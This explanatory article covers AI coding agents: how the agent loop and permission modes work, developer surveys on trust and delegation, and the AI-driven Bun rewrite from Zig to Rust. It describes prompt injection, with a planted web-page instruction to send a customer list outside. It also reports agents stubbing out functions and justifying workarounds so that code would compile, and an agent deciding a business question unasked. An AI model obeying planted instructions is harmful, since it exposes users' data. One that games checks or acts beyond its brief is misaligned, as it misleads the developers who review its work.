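# How far AI coding assistants are trusted with multi-file software work, and the risks of bad instructions

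## How coding assistants came to change whole repositories

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, to help people write or change software. The best known include GitHub Copilot, from the Microsoft-owned code-hosting company; Cursor, a code editor built around such models; Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic; and Codex, from OpenAI. Early assistants completed the line a programmer was typing, while current ones can take a request in plain English, read a project, change a dozen files, run the tests and return the finished work.

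A repository is a folder that holds a project's code and the full history of its changes. On most teams, programmers propose changes in a pull request, which colleagues can read, instead of editing the main copy directly. Someone then merges the pull request into the main copy. Assistants can now do nearly every step of this process, and developers disagree about which steps a person should still do or at least look at.

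### From the next line to the whole project

Editors were completing code long before language models arrived. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large border and security databases, traces the practice back some 30 years to Microsoft's IntelliSense, which worked from the grammar of the programming language. GitHub Copilot, launched as a preview in June 2021, expanded the scale of completion by suggesting "whole lines or entire functions" (GitHub, 2021). Its suggestions took effect only when the programmer accepted them. It was first released to a small group of testers as an extension to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021). It ran on OpenAI's Codex model, which is different from the coding agents that OpenAI now calls Codex.

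Coding assistants next gained chat, after ChatGPT launched in 2022. Programmers could now ask how to approach a problem as well as have a known solution typed faster, and Copilot replaced much of their use of Stack Overflow, a website where they looked up answers. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, also grew from roughly one file to a useful part of a repository, and researchers found ways to choose what went into it. RepoCoder, a 2023 system that eu-LISA describes, searched the repository for code similar to the unfinished code, gave the results to the model, and repeated the process.

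In 2024 assistants began to edit several files together. Cursor added Composer, which Cursor's *Changelog* called an "experimental multi-file editing feature". The company was patching it by late July and enabled it for all paying users in a later version. GitHub announced its own version, Copilot Edits, that October. The programmer still chose which files the assistant could change and reviewed the proposed edits one by one.

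That arrangement loosened in 2025. In February, GitHub previewed an "agent mode" in which Copilot determined which extra steps a request required, read the errors its code produced, and tried again. Claude Code appeared at about the same time, and OpenAI's command-line Codex followed in April. These tools are coding agents, assistants that work in a loop of reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. GitHub's February announcement also previewed a cloud agent, to which a developer could assign a task and get back a pull request.

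Coding tools then began running several agents at once. Cursor 2.0, released in autumn 2025, could run up to eight agents on a single prompt, according to its release notes, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code so that they would not overwrite one another's changes. By 2026 Claude Code and VS Code also supported separate working copies for parallel sessions, and a later Cursor release allowed changes across more than one repository.

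### The agent loop, step by step

A coding agent combines a language model, which can only take in and produce text, with an ordinary program that engineers call the harness. The harness has tools for searching, opening and changing files, and for running commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in OpenAI's product. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the reply is a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool request.

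Take an invented case. A company runs a booking website and wants its reminders to arrive at a reasonable hour, so a developer types: "store each customer's time zone". To work, the change has to reach five places:

- a database migration, which is a script that alters the structure of the database, in this case by adding a column;
- the data model, the code that describes a customer to the rest of the program;
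- the interface (programmers say API) through which the website and the phone app fetch and save customer records;
- the form where customers fill in their details;
- the tests, small programs that check whether the others behave.

The developer's five words are a small part of the first prompt. In Codex they come after the model's general instructions, the list of tools, a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask for approval, any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. The prompt contains none of the company's code yet, so the model's first reply will probably be a request to search for "customer". The harness returns a list of matching files, and over the next few rounds the agent opens the data model, a recent migration whose pattern it can copy, the interface code, the form and the existing tests. The harness adds the text of each file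 to the context window.

The agent then writes a new migration, adds a field to the data model, extends the interface to accept and return the value, puts a drop-down list on the form and writes two or three tests. It runs the migration on a practice copy of the database and starts the test suite. Suppose four old tests fail because they create customers with no time zone and the new column does not allow blanks. The error messages go into the prompt, the agent changes the column to allow blanks, and the tests pass. The agent has now made a business decision, that a customer may have no time zone, without asking the developer.

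The agent stops when the model produces a closing message instead of another tool request. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a Claude Code turn ends when Claude "judges it has completed the task or needs additional context". Passing tests inform that judgement, but the basic loop has no outside check on it. In VS Code, an experimental setting lets a second, smaller model decide instead.

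Long tasks can also fill the context window, which has a fixed size. Bolin notes that an agent could do this in one turn by making hundreds of tool calls. When the conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. For example, a developer's opening instruction to leave the billing code alone could be gone by the time the agent reaches that code.

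### Why many files are harder than one function

A single function usually comes with a description, some inputs and the expected outputs, which is everything needed to write it. Early test results show how much that helps. eu-LISA reports that in 2021 the original Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval, a set of short, handwritten Python problems. When SWE-bench later tested newer models on real repositories with descriptions of real faults, most of them resolved about 2% of the faults. By early 2026 the leading models resolved about 77% on a revised version of that test, though eu-LISA cautions that models may have trained on the code in these tests.

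One difficulty with the time-zone request is hidden dependencies. For example, a nightly program in the repository might export customer records to the accounts department and identify each column by its position, so a new column could push the others out of place. Nothing in that program refers to time zones, and if its programmer wrote "client" where everyone else wrote "customer", the agent will miss it when searching.

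Other knowledge is not in the repository. The company may store time zones as place names such as "Europe/Madrid" and never as a number of hours from Greenwich, because that number changes with daylight saving time. Perhaps only two people on the team know this rule, having learned it when reminders went out at the wrong time for a week. An agent that finds no example to copy has no reason to prefer either format, since both look reasonable.

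Other faults appear only when the parts run together. The form might send "Madrid" while the interface requires "Europe/Madrid". If the tests for the form use an invented reply from the interface, and the tests for the interface use an invented submission from the form, both sets pass, and the save fails when a real customer first tries it. Human programmers make this mistake too, but a single agent that writes the form, the interface and both sets of tests can repeat one wrong assumption in all of them, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

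GitHub acknowledges in its guidance that its cloud agent may produce code that looks valid but does not match what the developer meant. It recommends that tasks include a clear description, complete criteria for success and pointers to the files that need changing. This is sound advice, but it means developers must find some of those files themselves, which is work they hoped to delegate.

### Where agents run and what they can reach

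An agent in an editor or a terminal works on the developer's own machine. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That covers build tools, system utilities, scripts and any outside service the developer has connected. By default, Cursor's agent can read files outside the project folder without asking. On a typical machine, an agent adding a time-zone column may be able to reach the developer's passwords, other clients' projects and, if the developer has access to it, the live customer database.

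A cloud agent runs on a remote machine and is more limited in what it can change. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot gets a temporary environment for each task, can change one repository on one branch (a separate line of work), opens at most one pull request, and stops after 59 minutes even if the work is unfinished. It cannot push changes directly to the main code. But it can see and edit files that administrators have configured Copilot to ignore elsewhere. It can also start work automatically, either on a schedule or when someone reports a fault.

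On the developer's machine, the traditional safeguard is the permission prompt, which the agent shows the user before it edits a file or runs a command. Auto-approval turns these prompts off. The main products now also offer a middle option, in which a second model screens the agent's actions and blocks any that look risky.

| Product | Asks before most changes | A second model screens actions | Runs nearly everything unasked | Starting or recommended setting |
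|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual | Auto | Bypass permissions | Auto |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual permissions | Assisted permissions | Allow all; Autopilot | Manual permissions |
| Cursor | Allowlist, with the list left empty | Auto-review | Run Everything | Auto-review |

Some entries in the last column changed during 2026. Cursor withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users in May and released Auto-review as the recommended default a week later, according to its *Run Modes* page. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, whereas Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* had still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise customers. Copilot in VS Code still asks for approval unless the user or an employer changes the setting. Convenience explains much of the move away from manual approval. In manual mode, the time-zone task could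 easily produce a dozen prompts, and a developer running several agents at once would have to answer the prompts from every agent.

Cursor and Microsoft each warn that the second model can allow actions it should block and block actions it should allow. Even in manual mode, VS Code runs common read-only commands without a prompt, and a user who approves a command once can extend the approval to later variants of it. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". A sandbox is a firmer boundary, a restricted environment that limits what a command can reach even after someone has approved it. Since June 2026, GitHub has also let company administrators stop staff from using full auto-approval, "also known as 'yolo mode'" (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

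Approval matters most for actions that can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the new form or the new data model with a keystroke. Restoring those files doesn't reverse a migration that has run on the live database or retract anything the agent has sent to another company's server.

A rules file, such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's own CLAUDE.md, sits in the repository and gives agents standing instructions on how to run the tests, how to name things and what to leave alone. Claude Code loads its file at the start of each session, and Anthropic advises putting lasting rules there because instructions in the conversation may disappear when the harness shortens it. A one-line rule that the company stores time zones as place names would have settled the format. But a rules file is only text in the prompt, so it makes the right behaviour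 more likely without guaranteeing it. Blocking the wrong behaviour takes a permission setting or a sandbox.

### Four things called trust

When developers say that they trust a coding assistant, or don't, they may be talking about any of four decisions.

The mildest form of trust is using the tool at all. A developer can ask where the repository stores customer details, read the answer sceptically, and write every line of code herself. Surveys suggest that such use is weak evidence of confidence. In the Stack Overflow survey that eu-LISA cites, more than 80% of engineers used AI tools, but 46% distrusted their accuracy.

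Letting the assistant write the code takes more trust, but how much more depends on what the developer does with the code afterwards. A developer who has an agent draft a migration and then checks each line relies on the agent for speed but still uses her own judgement.

Letting an agent act without asking first can endanger the machine, data and accounts it can reach while it works, even if the developer later throws all the code away. Because vendors choose the default settings, a developer may be trusting the agent in this way without having thought about it.

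Merging a coding agent's work without reading it can affect everyone who uses the software. GitHub tells users to review and test its cloud agent's output before every merge, and it designed the agent to allow for this. For instance, when a developer asked the agent to amend an existing pull request, GitHub had it put the changes in a second pull request, leaving the original unchanged until someone accepted them.

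A developer can be trusting in one of these decisions and cautious in another. One might give an agent complete freedom inside a sealed-off machine and then read every line it produced, while another might approve each command by hand and then, tired of approving things, merge the result without opening it. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats reviewing an agent's actions and reviewing its changes as separate controls. Survey answers about "trust in AI" are hard to compare because they could refer to any of these four decisions.

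### Three kinds of bad instruction

All of this assumes that the agent has received a sensible request from someone entitled to make it. That assumption can fail in three ways, which differ in who, if anyone, intends harm.

A mistaken instruction is a request made in good faith that is wrong, ambiguous or incomplete. "Store each customer's time zone as a number of hours from Greenwich" is wrong for any customer whose clocks change in spring. The original five-word instruction is incomplete because it doesn't say whether the field may be blank or what should happen to existing customers. The helpful response may be to ask a question or object before starting.

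A harmful request comes from a user who intends damage, such as someone who asks the agent to write software that steals saved passwords or to build a hidden way into an employer's customer database. The agent understands what it is being asked to do, so preventing the harm depends on whether it refuses. Many requests are hard to classify from their wording because people who defend computer systems write some of the same programs as people who attack them.

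A planted instruction is text that a third party puts in material the agent will read, such as a bug report, a web page or the documentation for a software library, so that the agent will obey it. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, while looking up how to handle time zones, the agent might open a page containing an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The developer never sees the instruction and would never have agreed to it.

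The loop creates this opening because it puts the contents of files and web pages into the same prompt as the user's request. Codex ranks each message, and Bolin lists the ranks in order as system, developer, user and assistant. But it gives the user's standing instructions the same rank as the user's own request. If an outsider slips a line into a rules file, the agent may therefore treat it as having the user's authority.

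## What developers hand over and what they keep

By the middle of 2026, most professional developers were using coding agents every week, and agents were writing a little under half of their code. Developers have been slower to let agents decide whether the code is good. The evidence comes mainly from two large annual surveys, one by JetBrains and one by Stack Overflow, and both companies have a commercial interest in the answers. JetBrains sells code editors and its own coding agent. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that chatbots have partly replaced, promotes itself as a source of human-verified answers.

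### Using agents at all

According to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% of professional developers used a coding agent at work at least once a week, and 68% used one every day. The company surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. It counted both cloud agents and agents on the developer's own machine. It also counted testers, data analysts and architects who write code as professional developers, though about nine in ten respondents were programmers or software engineers.

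Since January, Claude Code had risen from 18% of developers to 39%, and Codex from 3% to 16%. Cursor had fallen from 18% to 12%, with its steepest drop in China. Copilot, the former market leader, was at 21%, down from 29% a year earlier. These shares overlap because many developers use more than one tool, but 31% said they used Claude Code most.

JetBrains ran its survey in eight languages, set quotas for each region, and reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its own products, but it could not control who volunteered. A French call for participants, *JetBrains lance l'enquête 2026 sur l'Écosystème des Développeurs* (2026), asked for half an hour of people's time and offered a chance to win a MacBook Pro, with an extra prize for those who recruited the most colleagues. People who will spend half an hour answering questions about programming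 tools are probably keener on new ones than the average developer, and reweighting by region does not correct for that. In its notes on the previous year's survey, JetBrains (2025) conceded that it could not completely rule out "unexpected data fluctuations".

Stack Overflow's figures for the same summer are considerably lower. Its survey received 30,903 responses from 169 countries between June and August. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% of respondents used coding assistants or agents and 17.2% used no AI tools.

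Part of the gap comes from who answered. Anyone can take part in Stack Overflow's survey, including people who only code on the side. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the company finds respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A developer who now takes every question to a chatbot is therefore less likely to see the invitation. Stack Overflow's *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026) also acknowledged that some users in China might have trouble reaching the survey, and JetBrains found Chinese developers to be among the heaviest users of agents. As estimates for working professionals, JetBrains' 90% is more likely to be too high than too low, and Stack Overflow's 66% is probably too low.

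Those who do use agents tend to use them a lot. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that more than half of employed developers who used coding agents had relied on them for over 60% of their development tasks in the past month, a finding from JetBrains' full annual report, published in November. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of daily AI users in Stack Overflow's survey spent at least four hours a day with the tools.

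### Letting agents write the code

Weekly use doesn't measure how much work agents do, since a developer who asks an agent one question a week counts as a weekly user. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains asked respondents to divide up the code they had produced for work in the previous month. The averages were about 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written by the developers with AI help, and 27% written by the developers without AI.

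Those add up to 112%. JetBrains says this is mainly because respondents picked a range for each category, and it counted each range as its midpoint. A developer whose real split is 85%, 10% and 5% would tick "81%–99%" once and "1%–20%" twice, and JetBrains would count her as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111%. Respondents can also misjudge their own work, and JetBrains discarded only badly inconsistent answers, such as those where the low ends of the ranges added up to more than 150%. Someone who claimed that agents had written 61–80% of her code and that she had written another 61–80% with AI help would have stayed in the sample.

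If the overcount is spread evenly across the three categories, the share that agents wrote is closer to 42% than 47%. Both figures rely on respondents' memory of a month's work, since JetBrains did not inspect their repositories. JetBrains also did not ask what happened to the code next, so the figures don't show how much of it developers read.

The averages also combine very different ways of working. About 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code. When JetBrains grouped respondents by the similarity of their answers, 31% fell into a group that had agents write 84% of their code on average. The largest group, 47% of developers, worked mostly alongside AI but had agents write about 40% of their code. The remaining 23% wrote around three quarters of their code without AI.

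Heavy delegation was most common among developers who mainly used Codex, 42% of whom had agents write over 80% of their code. The figure was 32% for Claude Code and 28% for Cursor. It was 13% for Copilot, according to @IT's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), a Japanese news report on the same survey. JetBrains suspects that Codex's generous usage limits attracted advanced users, while Claude Code became popular enough to attract a wider range of users, so the gap doesn't show that Codex does better work. Copilot still offers the line completion it started with, so a developer can use it all day without starting an agent.

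The share of code written by agents also varies by programming language. Developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported that agents wrote 54–55% of their code on average, and those who work in Java or Python reported 48–51%. C and C++ developers still wrote 38% by hand. JetBrains doesn't explain the difference, but one possible reason is that C and C++ often control physical equipment, and an agent can't easily run tests that need a machine on somebody's desk. The regional gap is wider. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% of developers had agents write over 80% of their code, twice the share in Europe and the UK.

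In @IT's breakdown, the most experienced developers relied on agents the most. Among developers with six or more years of experience, 25% had agents write over 80% of their code, compared with 17% of those with three to five years and 18% of those with one or two. Beginners did more of the writing themselves with AI help.

Experienced developers were also less likely to think AI's solutions were better than their own. IT之家 reports that 47% of those with 16 or more years' experience thought so, compared with 60% of those with one or two years. Some of that gap would appear even if both groups judged the agent's code identically, because each compared it with their own code, and experienced developers presumably write better code. Still, the developers who handed over the most were generally not those who thought most highly of the results. They also gave the agent more to work with, including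 project background, rules files, specifications and ways of checking its work.

### The tasks developers keep

JetBrains has also asked developers which tasks they would be willing to leave to AI. It published the latest answers on 19 October, and @IT (2026) reported how they had changed over a year.

| Task | Willing, April to June 2025 | Willing, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
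| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 38% | 60% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Debugging | 24% | 46% |
| Code review | 33% | 43% |

JetBrains reported the share of developers who were not ready to hand over debugging, which fell from 76% to 54%. The debugging row shows 100% minus that share.

Application logic is the part of a program that contains the rules of the business, such as when a booking website should send a reminder. In its 2025 survey, JetBrains listed application logic and debugging among the "creative and complex tasks" that developers preferred to keep. A year later, half of developers were willing to hand over application logic, while willingness to hand over code review had risen by only ten points. In 2025 developers were more willing to hand over review than application logic, but by 2026 review was the task they were least willing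 to hand over.

That makes sense if developers see themselves as the last check on the agent's work, but the tasks are harder to separate in practice than in a questionnaire. The agent in the time-zone example was debugging when it allowed blanks in the new column, and that change also decided a question about the business. A developer who lets a coding agent write application logic has also let it do some of the debugging.

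Developers also use AI less where mistakes would do the most harm. In January 2026, Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work within the past year. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 88% used it for prototypes, 83% for non-critical internal software, 73% for software that customers use, and 58% for critical services. These figures don't show how much of the code AI wrote. Because Sonar left out developers who had not used AI at work, all four shares would be lower among all developers.

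### Letting agents act without asking

None of these figures measures how closely developers supervise an agent while it works. JetBrains' 47% includes code from agents that asked for approval before every command and from agents that never asked, and its figure for daily use also combines the two.

Default settings are indirect evidence that supervision has loosened. Claude Code, the most popular tool in JetBrains' survey, now starts most customers in auto mode, and a smaller share of developers use Copilot, which still asks for approval by default. This does not necessarily mean developers have become more trusting, because some will have only switched tools or installed an update.

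Experienced developers tend to give the agent a specification and a way to check its own work. This suggests a different form of control, in which the developer sets the conditions at the start and looks at the result at the end. It can work well for catching faulty code, but it offers less protection against an agent that deletes something or sends data to the wrong place halfway through.

### Accepting work without reading it

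Sonar's survey comes closest to measuring whether developers read the code they accept. It found that 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history). ITPro covered the survey in *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, whose headline says that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code.

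That overstates the finding. The other 52% did not say that they *always* checked, and they will include people who check nearly everything but let an obvious one-line change through. Committing also comes before merging. A developer might commit an agent's work unread, then read it before opening a pull request that a colleague reads again, or nobody might read it at all. Sonar's figure doesn't distinguish these cases, and Sonar sells a remedy for unchecked code, so it has a reason to present the result in the more alarming way.

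It does show that checking is far from universal, even among people who say they have doubts. Among JetBrains' respondents, 58% said AI had increased the time they spent on review, but 43% were willing to leave code review entirely to AI. If a team did that, one model could write a change, another could approve it, and the team could merge it before anyone had read it.

### What developers say about trust

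Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that 29% of developers in its 2025 survey trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 40%. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) gives 33%, down from 43%, for the same survey. Both report that trust fell by about ten points while use rose. The most common complaint, from 45% of respondents, was about solutions that were "almost right, but not quite".

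@IT (2026) reported that almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could verify its work, while 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. The 2025 figure of about 30% measured trust in the accuracy of AI's output, whereas both 2026 figures come with a condition, so the results don't show that trust rose from about 30% to nearly 50%. A developer who thinks that agents are wrong a third of the time could have said in 2025 that she didn't trust their accuracy, and in 2026 that she trusted them when she could check their work, without having changed her mind.

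Our World in Data notes two other changes to the survey. The question about using AI tools "in your development process" became one about using AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and Stack Overflow stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. Even the figures for use are therefore not strictly comparable from year to year.

The 6.6% figure is also hard to interpret, because respondents could have understood "important decisions" in different ways. One might have pictured choosing a database for a product, and another deciding whether to merge a change to the payment system. Either way, 6.6% is very low for tools that most respondents use, and it fits with developers' reluctance to hand over code review. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, told TechRadar that developers' skepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard" as agents become more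 autonomous, although this is true only where the skepticism leads someone to check the agents' work.

### Why developers use tools they distrust

Counting checking as part of the job resolves much of the apparent contradiction. Suppose the time-zone change would take a developer four hours by hand. Describing it to an agent takes her 15 minutes, checking the result takes another 75, and half the time the result is so poor that she discards it and writes the whole change herself. On average, she spends an hour and a half on the agent and two hours on rewriting, for a total of three and a half hours. She therefore saves an average of half an hour even though the agent fails half the time.

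In general, if a task takes *h* hours by hand and the agent's attempt fails with probability *p*, delegating saves time whenever describing the task and checking the result together take less than (1 − *p*) × *h*. In the example, the limit is two hours. If checking alone took two hours, the average would rise to four and a quarter hours, and she would do better without the agent. So for a developer who intends to check the work, the time checking takes can matter as much as the agent's reliability, and "I trust it when I can verify its work" is a sensible position. Checking time also helps explain why experienced developers delegate more while thinking less of the results, since they can probably spot a bad change sooner.

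Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, interpreted the 2025 results similarly, describing developers as treating AI like "a fast, fallible collaborator" and calling "trust but verify" their default way of working. Sonar's figures suggest that this is too generous, since about half of its respondents didn't always verify. The calculation above shows why. Checking is the most time-consuming part of using the agent, so a developer in a hurry saves the most time by skipping it. She saves that time immediately, but any fault she missed may not surface for weeks, and a colleague may be the one who finds it.

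Some developers also use AI because they feel pressure to. In a survey by Atlassian, which makes project management software, four in ten developers said they used AI more than they needed to because they felt it was expected of them. Six in ten said their employer treated AI use as a measure of productivity, according to ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*. JetBrains found that 51% of technical managers said their organisation tracked how many tokens (the small units of text that models process and vendors charge for) its developers used, as @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports. Only 30% thought this was one of the most useful measures. Fewer organisations, 28%, tracked the time AI had saved. Token counts also rise when an agent fails and the developer has to run it again.

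## Three views of how much to hand over

Some engineers defend merging an agent's work without reading it on principle, as long as something other than reading catches the errors, though many developers who do this are just short of time. Others think a person has to understand every change before it is merged. Security specialists tend to worry less about the finished code than about what an agent could do with a developer's files and passwords if a stranger managed to give it instructions. Much of the argument in 2026 was about Bun, a project that an engineer had agents translate from one programming language to another in 11 days.

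### Hand over the task and check the result

Reading code is only one way to find mistakes in it. A test suite, a project's full collection of tests, can check thousands of behaviours in the time a person takes to read a few pages. Version history keeps every earlier state of the code, so a team that finds a fault after merging can restore a version from before the fault. If errors are this easy to find and undo, the argument goes, people should spend their time describing what they want and building the checks, and read code only where those checks find a problem.

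Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), explains that he wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from code that used memory after releasing it, released it twice or never released it. The compiler for the Rust language, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig by hand, and says the team would never have done it. He has an interest in the result, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he did much of the port with an unreleased version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

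Sumner began on 3 May 2026 by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded the answers in a table. He read both documents, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

The work ran through about 50 automated workflows. Most used the same loop, in which one agent wrote or repaired a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At peak, 64 copies of Claude ran at once. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they had a complete draft in about two days.

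None of the code worked yet. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as the agents' next list of tasks. Once the code compiled, the agents worked through the commands that crashed and then the tests that failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the port. He had checked that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

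Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output for recurring faults. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code. For example, when he asked agents to make the code compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within a few hours. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port on these grounds, arguing that it was an engineering procedure, the opposite of typing one request and hoping.

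The merged change added just over a million lines, and the model use cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Reading those lines at 400 an hour, 40 hours a week, would have taken one person more than a year, over a third of the work Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take. The test suite ran between 1.0 and 1.4 million checks on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures.

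The port has held up reasonably well. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, which the programmer Simon Willison confirmed in *9 posts tagged “bun”* by finding 563 Rust file names inside his own copy. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, repeated a test in which the old version had leaked memory until the system shut it down. The new version's memory use stayed flat. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, so Sumner waited three months after merging the code before recommending it to everyone. Users who had problems could also go back to the last Zig version.

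Still, a port is about the best case for this way of working. The old program showed almost everything the new one should do, and Sumner already knew it thoroughly. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged against the Rust version. Rust's compiler provided another objective check. An ordinary request offers much less to check the work against. When the agent in the time-zone example decided that a customer could have no time zone, there was no earlier version of the feature to compare with, and no test covered the question because nobody had considered it.

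Paul Dix, a software engineer whom Willison quotes, thinks this objection understates the achievement. He believes that anyone who can build a way to verify the result and give proper direction can get complex, reliable software out of an agent. That may be right, but building the verification is a large job. Bun had its tests before the 11 days began, and the $165,000 doesn't include their cost.

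Uber provides evidence from more ordinary work. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Uday Kiran Medisetty, 2026) attributes more than 70% of the company's pull requests to agents running on engineers' own machines or in the cloud. A growing share of agent sessions start without a person, such as when a test run fails or an alarm goes off. One agent reviews every pull request, and Uber chose its model by testing candidates on real pull requests with known bugs. For the agents it runs centrally, Uber also tracks how often it has to undo a merged change. This is a way for a large company to check results instead of lines of code, though Medisetty doesn't publish the rate of undone changes.

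Libnanews points out that pull requests vary greatly in size, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that agents write 70% of the code. The summary of a conference talk by Medisetty and Huda (2026), *Agentic SDLC at Uber*, says more loosely that 70% of pull requests "involve" agents, which could include a change that an engineer mostly wrote. Earlier in the year, Uber's chief executive said that autonomous agents produced nearly 10% of committed code, according to The Mainstream's *Uber says AI coding tools boosted productivity by 25%*. Medisetty also mentions human reviews and cases that agents refer to a person. Uber's engineers have clearly handed over a great deal of drafting, but the figures don't show that they merge the drafts without reading them.

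### A person must understand every change

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, published the day after Sumner's account, Andrew Kelley (2026) questioned Sumner's trust in the tests. Sumner relied on them to check a million lines of code that nobody had fully read, but the same tests had missed all the memory bugs that made him want to leave Zig. Kelley is hardly neutral, since he created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner well before the port, but his question doesn't depend on his neutrality.

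Part of the answer is that a port's tests only have to show that the new program behaves like the old one, faults included. An old bug that they miss leaves users no worse off. But the tests can show this only for behaviour they exercise. Liu (2026), an engineer who wrote about the port two days after the merge, observed that a test suite checks known behaviour on known paths. It can miss what happens when an operation fails, when the system is under heavy load, or when several parts of the program change the same data at once.

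Sumner's own list of mistakes supports Liu's view. He counts 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it. His team has since fixed them all. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages and put a step the program needed inside a check. In Zig, that step ran in every version of Bun. In Rust, the compiler removes that kind of check from the version users install, so the step was removed too and the feature worked only in the developers' version.

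Another regression came from an agent that used 64 as a temporary stand-in for a larger value and said so in a comment. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit. The code compiled and passed the tests, and it was merged despite the comment and a review by two agents. A person reading that file might well have stopped at the comment, but perhaps not if they were 600,000 lines into the job.

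Supporters of the port can fairly say that nineteen regressions in a million lines is a low number, though it includes only those that somebody has noticed. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), released two weeks after the first stable version, fixed another 202 issues, but these shouldn't all be attributed to the port because Bun already had plenty of bugs.

Finding bugs is only one reason for people to understand code. Code records what a program does but much less often why, and the reasons tend to survive in the memories of the people who work on it. In the time-zone example, two people knew that the company stores place names. If agents write the next five features and nobody reads them closely, there may be nobody who knows the reasons behind them. Sumner asked how his team would maintain the new code, and chose a close translation so that anyone who knew the Zig would recognise the Rust. This preserved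 an understanding that people already had, but a new feature has no older version for them to remember.

This worry has some experimental support. Libnanews describes a study that Anthropic published in January 2026, in which 52 engineers, most of them junior, wrote two features with a library they hadn't used before. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, against 67% for those without. The assisted engineers who asked for explanations understood more than those who delegated everything, although that comparison was not randomised. The study covered one short session with people new to the library, so it is weak evidence about experts working on code they know.

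Zig itself has one of the strictest AI policies of any large open-source project. As of April 2026, according to Willison, contributors could not use language models to write pull requests, bug reports or comments on them, even to translate from another language. Loris Cro, who runs the Zig foundation's community work, bases the ban on the need to develop trusted contributors rather than on bad code. Maintainers often spend more time on a newcomer's first change than it is worth, in the hope that they can later trust the newcomer with larger ones. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because the maintainers are betting on the person, and they lose that bet if a model wrote the change, even if the code is perfect.

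Willison adds that a maintainer who has to review a stranger's AI-written change could often get the same result by prompting a model directly, without corresponding with the contributor.

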